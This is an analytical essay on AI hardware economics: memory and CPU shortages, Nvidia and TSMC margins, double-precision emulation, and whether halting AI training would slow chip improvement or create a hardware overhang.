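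Higher memory prices can cancel out progress in CPUs. Suppose a PC costs $800, of which $80 is for memory. If the price of memory triples, the PC costs $960, or 20% more. If computers otherwise improve by 12% a year for the same money, the buyer loses about a year and a half of progress.

CPUs were also in short supply. Intel said in October 2025 that it could not meet demand for chips made on its older nodes, and gave server CPUs priority over cheap PC chips. By February 2026 it was warning customers in China of waits of up to six months for some server models. AI data centres added to demand, but Intel had also stopped expanding its older factories, and many PC buyers preferred its older, cheaper chips to the new ones.

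Gamers paid for the early development of GPUs, but they now account for little of Nvidia's revenue. In its fiscal year 2026, about 90% of revenue came from data centres and about 7% from games. Ten years earlier, the data centre share was itself close to 7%. Gaming revenue fell from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 to $3.7 billion in the fourth, and Nvidia warned that limited supply would continue to hold it back. A gaming card earns far less than an AI chip for the same silicon and memory, so Nvidia has good reason to prioritize AI chips when either is scarce.

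Leading-edge wafers have also become more profitable for TSMC. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 47.4% in the third quarter of 2018 to 66.4% in the same quarter of 2026. Customers went from paying $1.90 per dollar of production cost to paying $2.98. Fuller factories and exchange rates explain part of the change, and AI demand probably explains much of the rest, since it lets TSMC charge more. Makers of phones and CPUs get newer nodes partly because of AI spending, but they pay a higher markup for them.

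The shortage should ease somewhat as new factories open. 张 reports that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, including a 3-nanometre factory in Arizona due to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and another in Taiwan due in the first half of 2028. Until then, the company is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

### Double-precision arithmetic

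The AI chips that scientists use may no longer suit their work. Simulations of weather, molecules or aircraft often use 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. For years, laboratories benefited from GPUs that AI buyers had helped to fund. But a 64-bit multiplier takes up a lot of chip area, and neural networks don't need it.

The table gives Nvidia's approximate peak speeds for double-precision matrix arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second.

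| Chip | Year | Double-precision speed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 |
| B200 | 2024 | 37 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.2 |

Nvidia removed nearly all double-precision (64-bit) hardware from the B300 to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic. The chip can read about a trillion 64-bit numbers per second from its memory. Multiplying a large matrix by a list of numbers, a common step in simulations, takes one multiplication and one addition for each matrix entry, so keeping up with the memory would require about two trillion operations per second. The B300 can do only 1.2 trillion, so arithmetic would limit the speed of a task that is normally limited by memory.

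Nvidia has responded by emulating double precision with the low-precision circuits. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, works like long multiplication. It cuts the 53 significant bits of each number into, for example, eight slices of seven bits. The chip multiplies matrices of slices exactly, then scales the results by their place value and adds them. Eight slices on each side make 64 products, but the chip can skip those too small to affect the answer, which leaves 36. Ignoring the time spent on slicing and adding, emulation is therefore faster whenever low-precision arithmetic is more than about 36 times as fast as native double-precision arithmetic. For its Rubin chip, announced for 2026, Nvidia lists 33 trillion operations per second with native double-precision circuits and 200 trillion for emulated matrix multiplication.

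This emulation works well for programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Many simulations instead update long lists of numbers one by one, or use matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Slicing a number takes too much work if the chip uses it only once or twice. Matrices with numbers of very different sizes also need more slices to keep the answer accurate. Engineers at AMD have questioned whether emulation that does well on benchmarks will be reliable in real simulations.

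Rubin's native speed suggests that Nvidia still sees some value in scientific customers, or at least in programs that emulation can't help. AMD has gone further by planning the MI430X, a separate version of its next AI chip with full double-precision hardware, for supercomputers such as Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. AMD builds these chips from chiplets, so scientists pay for only part of a new design.

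## Would AI chips stop improving if AI training were halted?

People who debate pausing AI development often disagree about what would happen to hardware. Opponents of a pause worry that chips would keep improving while the law stopped developers from training larger models. This would create a hardware overhang, a build-up of computing power that developers could use all at once when the pause ended, and AI might then advance dangerously fast. Supporters of a pause reply that chipmakers would invest less if their biggest customers stopped buying, so chips would improve more slowly.

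That reply rests on an economic argument with four premises:

1. General-purpose chips improve slowly.
2. AI chips improve faster, mainly because of design work specific to AI.
3. Only a market above a certain size can pay for that work.
4. A halt to AI training would push the market below that size.

If all four are true, the gains from AI-specific design would stall. AI chips would still get somewhat better, because buyers of phones, PCs and servers would keep paying for new process nodes.

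### The first three premises

There is good evidence that general-purpose chips improve slowly, though economists dispute the exact rate. Desktop processors probably gained 10% to 15% a year in performance per dollar between 2009 and 2019. The argument depends on this slow improvement because fast-improving CPUs could eventually replace AI chips that had stopped improving.

AI chips have improved much faster. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 30% a year as the historical rate. New process nodes account for at most a quarter or so of the doublings in peak speed since 2012, so most of the doublings came from AI-specific design. But several of the largest gains from that design, such as the shift to numbers with fewer bits, can hardly be repeated.

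Performance per dollar also depends on who sells the chip. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's sixth-generation TPU delivered 2.5 times as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, according to Epoch AI. Google designs its own TPUs, while Nvidia's price includes a gross margin of about 75%. When buyers switch to custom chips, measured progress speeds up even if nobody has designed a better chip.

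The third premise holds, but the required market is small compared with current spending on AI. In the earlier example of a chip that cost $500 million to design, the maker broke even at 109,000 chips, which did the work of about $1 billion worth of competing chips. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, a rate of about $430 billion a year. A market 1/400 that size could still pay for one new design. Progress at the present pace costs far more, because it requires several competing design teams and new generations of stacked memory and packaging that hardly anyone else buys.

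### How far demand would have to fall

Nvidia's operating expenses are a rough measure of what that pace costs. They include research, sales and administration, and were $9.2 billion in the October quarter. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs, so revenue of $12.3 billion would have covered those expenses. Sales could have fallen 89% before the company made an operating loss.

Customers outside data centres would supply a good part of that. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's Edge Computing business, which covers games, cars and other devices, brought in $8.2 billion. At the company's average margin, that would cover all $5.8 billion of Nvidia's operating expenses from a year earlier. Gaming cards probably earn a lower margin, though, and a company that had lost nine-tenths of its sales would probably cut its research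 budget.

Sales could fall a long way even if nobody switched off a chip, because they depend on how fast the stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the year-end stock was new. If the stock then stopped growing and owners replaced a fifth of it each year, they would buy only 30% as much computing power as they did in 2025. A similar fall would cut Nvidia's data centre revenue from its October 2026 level to about $32 billion a quarter. The drop could be deeper at first, because most of the chips are new and would not need replacing for years.

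The effect on chipmakers therefore depends on how much computing a halt stops and whether the remaining uses keep growing. The table gives rough estimates of how much computing each of four events would stop.

| Event | Share of AI computing it stops | Main uses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | 2–5% | nearly all present uses |
| Halt to all frontier training | 20–30% | inference, recommendation systems, cloud customers |
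| Ban that also covers inference | 40–90% | recommendation systems, science, driving |
| Collapse in investment | little at first | present uses, with few new data centres |

### A cap on the largest training runs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If new chips took three months to install, the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation took six months, their share was about half.

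Only part of this computing went to research and development. OpenAI split its 2025 total roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and about $2.7 billion on inference. If all five developers put 50% to 60% of their computing into R&D, their R&D used 19% to 23% of the world's AI computing.

The training runs that produce released models are a small part of that R&D. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they took up about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. If the shares are similar at the five large developers, final training runs use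 2% to 5% of the world's AI computing.

A cap would affect only the largest of those runs, and developers could use the freed chips for experiments, smaller models or paying customers. The cap would remove one reason to build enormous clusters, which might reduce demand for the fastest links between chips. Otherwise chipmakers would have nearly the same market as before, and premise 4 would be false. If the cap lasted for years and then ended suddenly, developers could immediately use much better chips than they had when it began.

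### A halt to all frontier training

A halt that also covered experiments would stop all of the five developers' R&D, which uses 19% to 23% of the world's AI computing power. That share is probably rising. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world's total tripled. If all five developers grew that fast, their R&D would use 25% to 31% of the total by the end of the year.

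The other 70% to 80% would still be legal. It includes inference for existing models, systems that recommend videos and choose advertisements, and the work of smaller developers and cloud customers. Inference has been growing faster than training. The analyst firm Futurum estimates that in one segment of the AI infrastructure market, training fell from 74% of spending in 2022 to 41% in 2025, and projects that it will fall to 28% by 2030. That segment was worth only about $39 billion in 2025, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of training's share of the whole market.

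Inference customers also pay for AI-specific design. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If training were halted, a chip built only for training would lose its market, but Google's separate inference chip would keep its market, as would stacked memory, which inference needs even more than training does.

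Developers could move their training chips to inference, which would reduce new orders for a while. If a halt freed 20% to 30% of the stock and the remaining uses kept tripling every year, they would absorb the freed chips in two to four months. If the remaining uses grew only 40% a year, absorbing them would take eight months to just over a year.

How fast inference would grow without new models is the largest uncertainty in this case. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because its newer models could do much more programming and other office work. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing and better AI. A training halt would break this loop. Opponents of a pause argue that companies have barely begun to use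 the models they already have, for example in robots. Wider use could sustain growth for several years, but growth would slow once most customers who could use the existing models were using them.

Both sides also cite the shortage of AI chips. Opponents of a pause say that production limits hold hardware back more than weak demand does. Epoch AI's finding that packaging and stacked memory were the bottlenecks in 2025 is good evidence of such limits, as is the rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices in the first months of 2026. If so, losing some customers would shorten the queue before it reduced production. Supporters of a pause point out that manufacturers expanded cautiously even during a boom, and would be more cautious still if their largest customers left. The two claims concern different periods, since a backlog can keep existing factories busy for a year or two, but what manufacturers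 build after that depends on expected sales.

The market for AI chips would probably stay far above the threshold after a training halt, even if the stock of computing stopped growing. Progress could still slow, because companies plan their research budgets around growth.

### A ban that also covers inference

The argument is strongest if a ban also stops people from using AI models. A ban on the five leading developers alone would idle about 40% to 50% of the world's AI computing, and a ban on all such models, whoever ran them, would idle much more.

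Recommendation systems would probably survive, and they use a lot of chips. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing for recommendations, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. Google owned about a quarter, used half of that for its cloud business, and divided the rest between Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendations. If those internal uses took half of the rest, the two companies' recommendation systems and similar services used about 11% of the world's AI computing. That figure is a rough guess, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that neither company's frontier work separates cleanly from its other AI work.

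The remaining chip users would have a huge supply of second-hand chips. If they needed 10% of the existing stock and their use grew 40% a year, they would not need a new chip for almost seven years. If they needed 60%, the idle chips would last a year and a half.

A new chip could still compete with a free old one by saving electricity. Suppose an old chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them all year costs about $1,050. A new chip that drew the same power and was three times as fast would replace three old ones and save about $2,100 a year, or $10,500 over five years. That could pay for both manufacturing and design if enough buyers wanted the chip. But a threefold gain in efficiency takes several years, so makers would have little reason to release a new chip every year.

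Sales to gamers would still fund new graphics chips, but not stacked memory or very large packages, and supercomputer centres buy too few of those to replace demand from AI companies. In this case premise 4 is mostly true, because AI chips would keep some sources of progress but lose most of the funding for the others, at least until the glut cleared.

### A collapse in investment

Demand could also collapse without any new law. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

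AI developers have committed to spending very large sums with these suppliers. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to go public lists $542 billion to $567 billion in future spending on computing and infrastructure, under contracts lasting one to 20 years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If many did, the contracts would protect chip sales only for as long as Anthropic could pay.

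But losing investors would be less severe than losing users. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Chips that bring in twice what they cost to run would stay in use even if investors stopped funding new ones. Growth would probably end, which cuts chip sales by around 70% in the earlier calculation. New Bitcoin mining chips still appeared despite Bitcoin price falls of about 80%.

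In *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, argues that each new manufacturing process costs more and improves chips less, and that customers outside AI don't want to pay the higher prices. He thinks AI has only postponed a crisis for chip manufacturing as a whole. If AI failed, he argues, advanced chipmaking would "become unsustainable" unless the industry cut its costs or found other buyers.

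Kumar thought in July 2025 that AI progress might already be stalling, but Nvidia's revenue doubled over the next year. His warning about what would happen if demand did collapse was too strong for 2025, when AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue. It becomes more plausible as that share rises towards the roughly 45% that TSMC's forecasts imply for 2029.

Even so, if TSMC meets those forecasts, the other 55% of its revenue would exceed its entire 2025 revenue. That should be enough to develop new nodes, though probably less often and with many factories half empty. CPUs and phone chips would then improve more slowly too. An investment collapse could therefore slow the progress shared with other chips that would keep AI chips improving after a milder halt.

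### When chipmakers would react

None of these events would change the chips due in the year after a halt began very much. An advanced chip takes up to two years to develop, so companies would already have paid for most of the work on those chips and would save little money by canceling them.

Nvidia has also committed to buying supplies in advance, and secwatch.observer reports that these commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia's production costs that quarter were about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at that rate. Nvidia could cancel or renegotiate some of them, but suppliers would have a strong reason to resist.

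After the first two years, the effect depends on how long people expect the halt to last. Suppose a company can spend $500 million on a new design that will earn $2 billion before design costs if the halt has ended by the time the chip is ready, and nothing otherwise. The project is worthwhile only if the chance that the halt ends in time is above 25%. A six-month halt with a firm end date would hardly affect such decisions. It might even increase orders, as developers prepared to resume training. An indefinite halt would stop many projects, even if it turned out to be short.

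Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that temporary bans tend to last. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. Investors would anticipate this and leave the industry quickly. Skilled workers would leave more slowly but also take longer to return.

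A halt would also probably affect many chip buyers at once. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. If one developer stopped alone, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, so chipmakers would lose many sales only if developers stopped together.

### Five years with and without a halt

Suppose that without a halt, AI chips' performance per dollar would grow 40% a year, which is between Epoch AI's figures of 30% historically and 49% recently. After five years, it would be 5.4 times as high as today. If a halt began today, chips already under development might sustain the 40% rate for two years. If improvement then slowed to 15% a year, close to the rate for CPUs, performance per dollar after five years would be 1.4² × 1.15³, or about 3.0 times today's level. If improvement instead stopped entirely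 after the first two years, it would be 2.0 times today's level.

| Yearly gain before the halt | No halt | 15% a year after two years | No gains after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 × | 2.6 × | 1.7 × |
| 40% | 5.4 × | 3.0 × | 2.0 × |
| 49% | 7.3 × | 3.4 × | 2.2 × |

The 15% figure may be too high for a severe halt. If only the progress from process nodes continued, AI chips would improve by 4% to 9% a year, and the total in the 40% case would be 2.2 to 2.5 times.

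The "no halt" column is probably too high, though, because its figures depend on chipmakers replacing the gains they are using up. If progress slowed to 25% a year after two years even with plenty of AI demand, chips would be 3.8 times as good after five years. A halt that reduced this to 3.0 would make them worse by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.8 if the 40% rate had continued. In this case, some of the slowdown attributed to the halt in the stall argument would have happened anyway.

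A halt could also change which improvements are possible. With fewer experiments, researchers would invent fewer new kinds of neural network, so chip designers would have fewer shortcuts to find. But if models stopped changing, Google could make the 10% to 20% of optimization it now gives up to keep its chips flexible. Each design would also sell for longer, though designers would reach the accelerator wall sooner.

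If AI training were halted, chip prices might change more than chip designs. At a 75% gross margin, a chip that costs $2,500 to make sells for $10,000. If weak demand pushed the margin down to 50%, the same chip would sell for $5,000. Buyers would get twice the performance per dollar, about as much as from two years of improvement at 40% a year. The gain would come only once and would leave Nvidia with less money for research, but anyone who looked only at performance per dollar could miss a stall in chip design.

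### The size of the overhang

After a five-year halt, a developer with the same budget as before could buy 5.4, 3.0 or 2.0 times as much computing power, depending on how much chips had improved. These gains are modest by AI standards. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the three gains would take about 13, eight and five months.

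At 49% a year, performance per dollar grows 3.3-fold in three years. Critics of a pause have sometimes assumed much larger gains, for example a 64-fold gain in three years from three new generations of graphics card, each four times as fast as the last.

The number of chips that companies buy during the halt matters more than how good each one is. The next table shows how the world's stock of AI computing power would grow over five years if spending on chips changed at once and then stayed level, and if no chips wore out. The five years start just after a year in which the stock tripled.

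| Yearly spending on chips | Chips keep gaining 40% a year | 15% after two years | No gains after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.2 × | 8.5 × | 7.2 × |
| Down 70% | 4.1 × | 3.2 × | 2.8 × |
| Down 95% | 1.5 × | 1.4 × | 1.3 × |

If spending stays the same, the stock grows at least sevenfold, even if chip design stops improving after two years. It barely grows if spending falls by 95%, even if chips improve as fast as ever. A cap on the largest training runs belongs near the top of the table and a lasting ban on inference near the bottom. But the ban would leave most of today's stock idle, and developers could use those chips as soon as it ended.

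Using a larger stock of chips for training would take some time. Owners could quickly move chips from inference to training, but this would leave less capacity for their paying customers. To use more chips than existing data centres hold, developers would have to build new data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest take about two years to build.

A lack of recent experience would also limit how fast developers could catch up. In one of two simple models in Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts, a developer that resumes training jumps straight to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped. He expects a result between the two, because a very large training run goes better if the developer has recently completed one a tenth of the size. The overhang also matters less if the government lifts its limits gradually, because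 developers then can't use all the extra computing power at once.

Heninger, working for AI Impacts, looked for past overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Few technologies have gone through an outside interruption that later ended completely, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence about AI.

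The land speed case still shows when an overhang can form. Jet engines kept improving because fast cars made up almost none of the market for them. But AI developers are among the largest buyers of GPUs and the only buyers of TPUs, so Heninger doubts that these chips would improve as usual during a pause. His reasoning applies well to a ban on both training and inference, but poorly to a cap on the largest training runs, which use perhaps 2% to 5% of AI computing. While such a cap lasted, the rest of the AI industry would keep paying for better chips, as the aircraft industry did for better jet engines.
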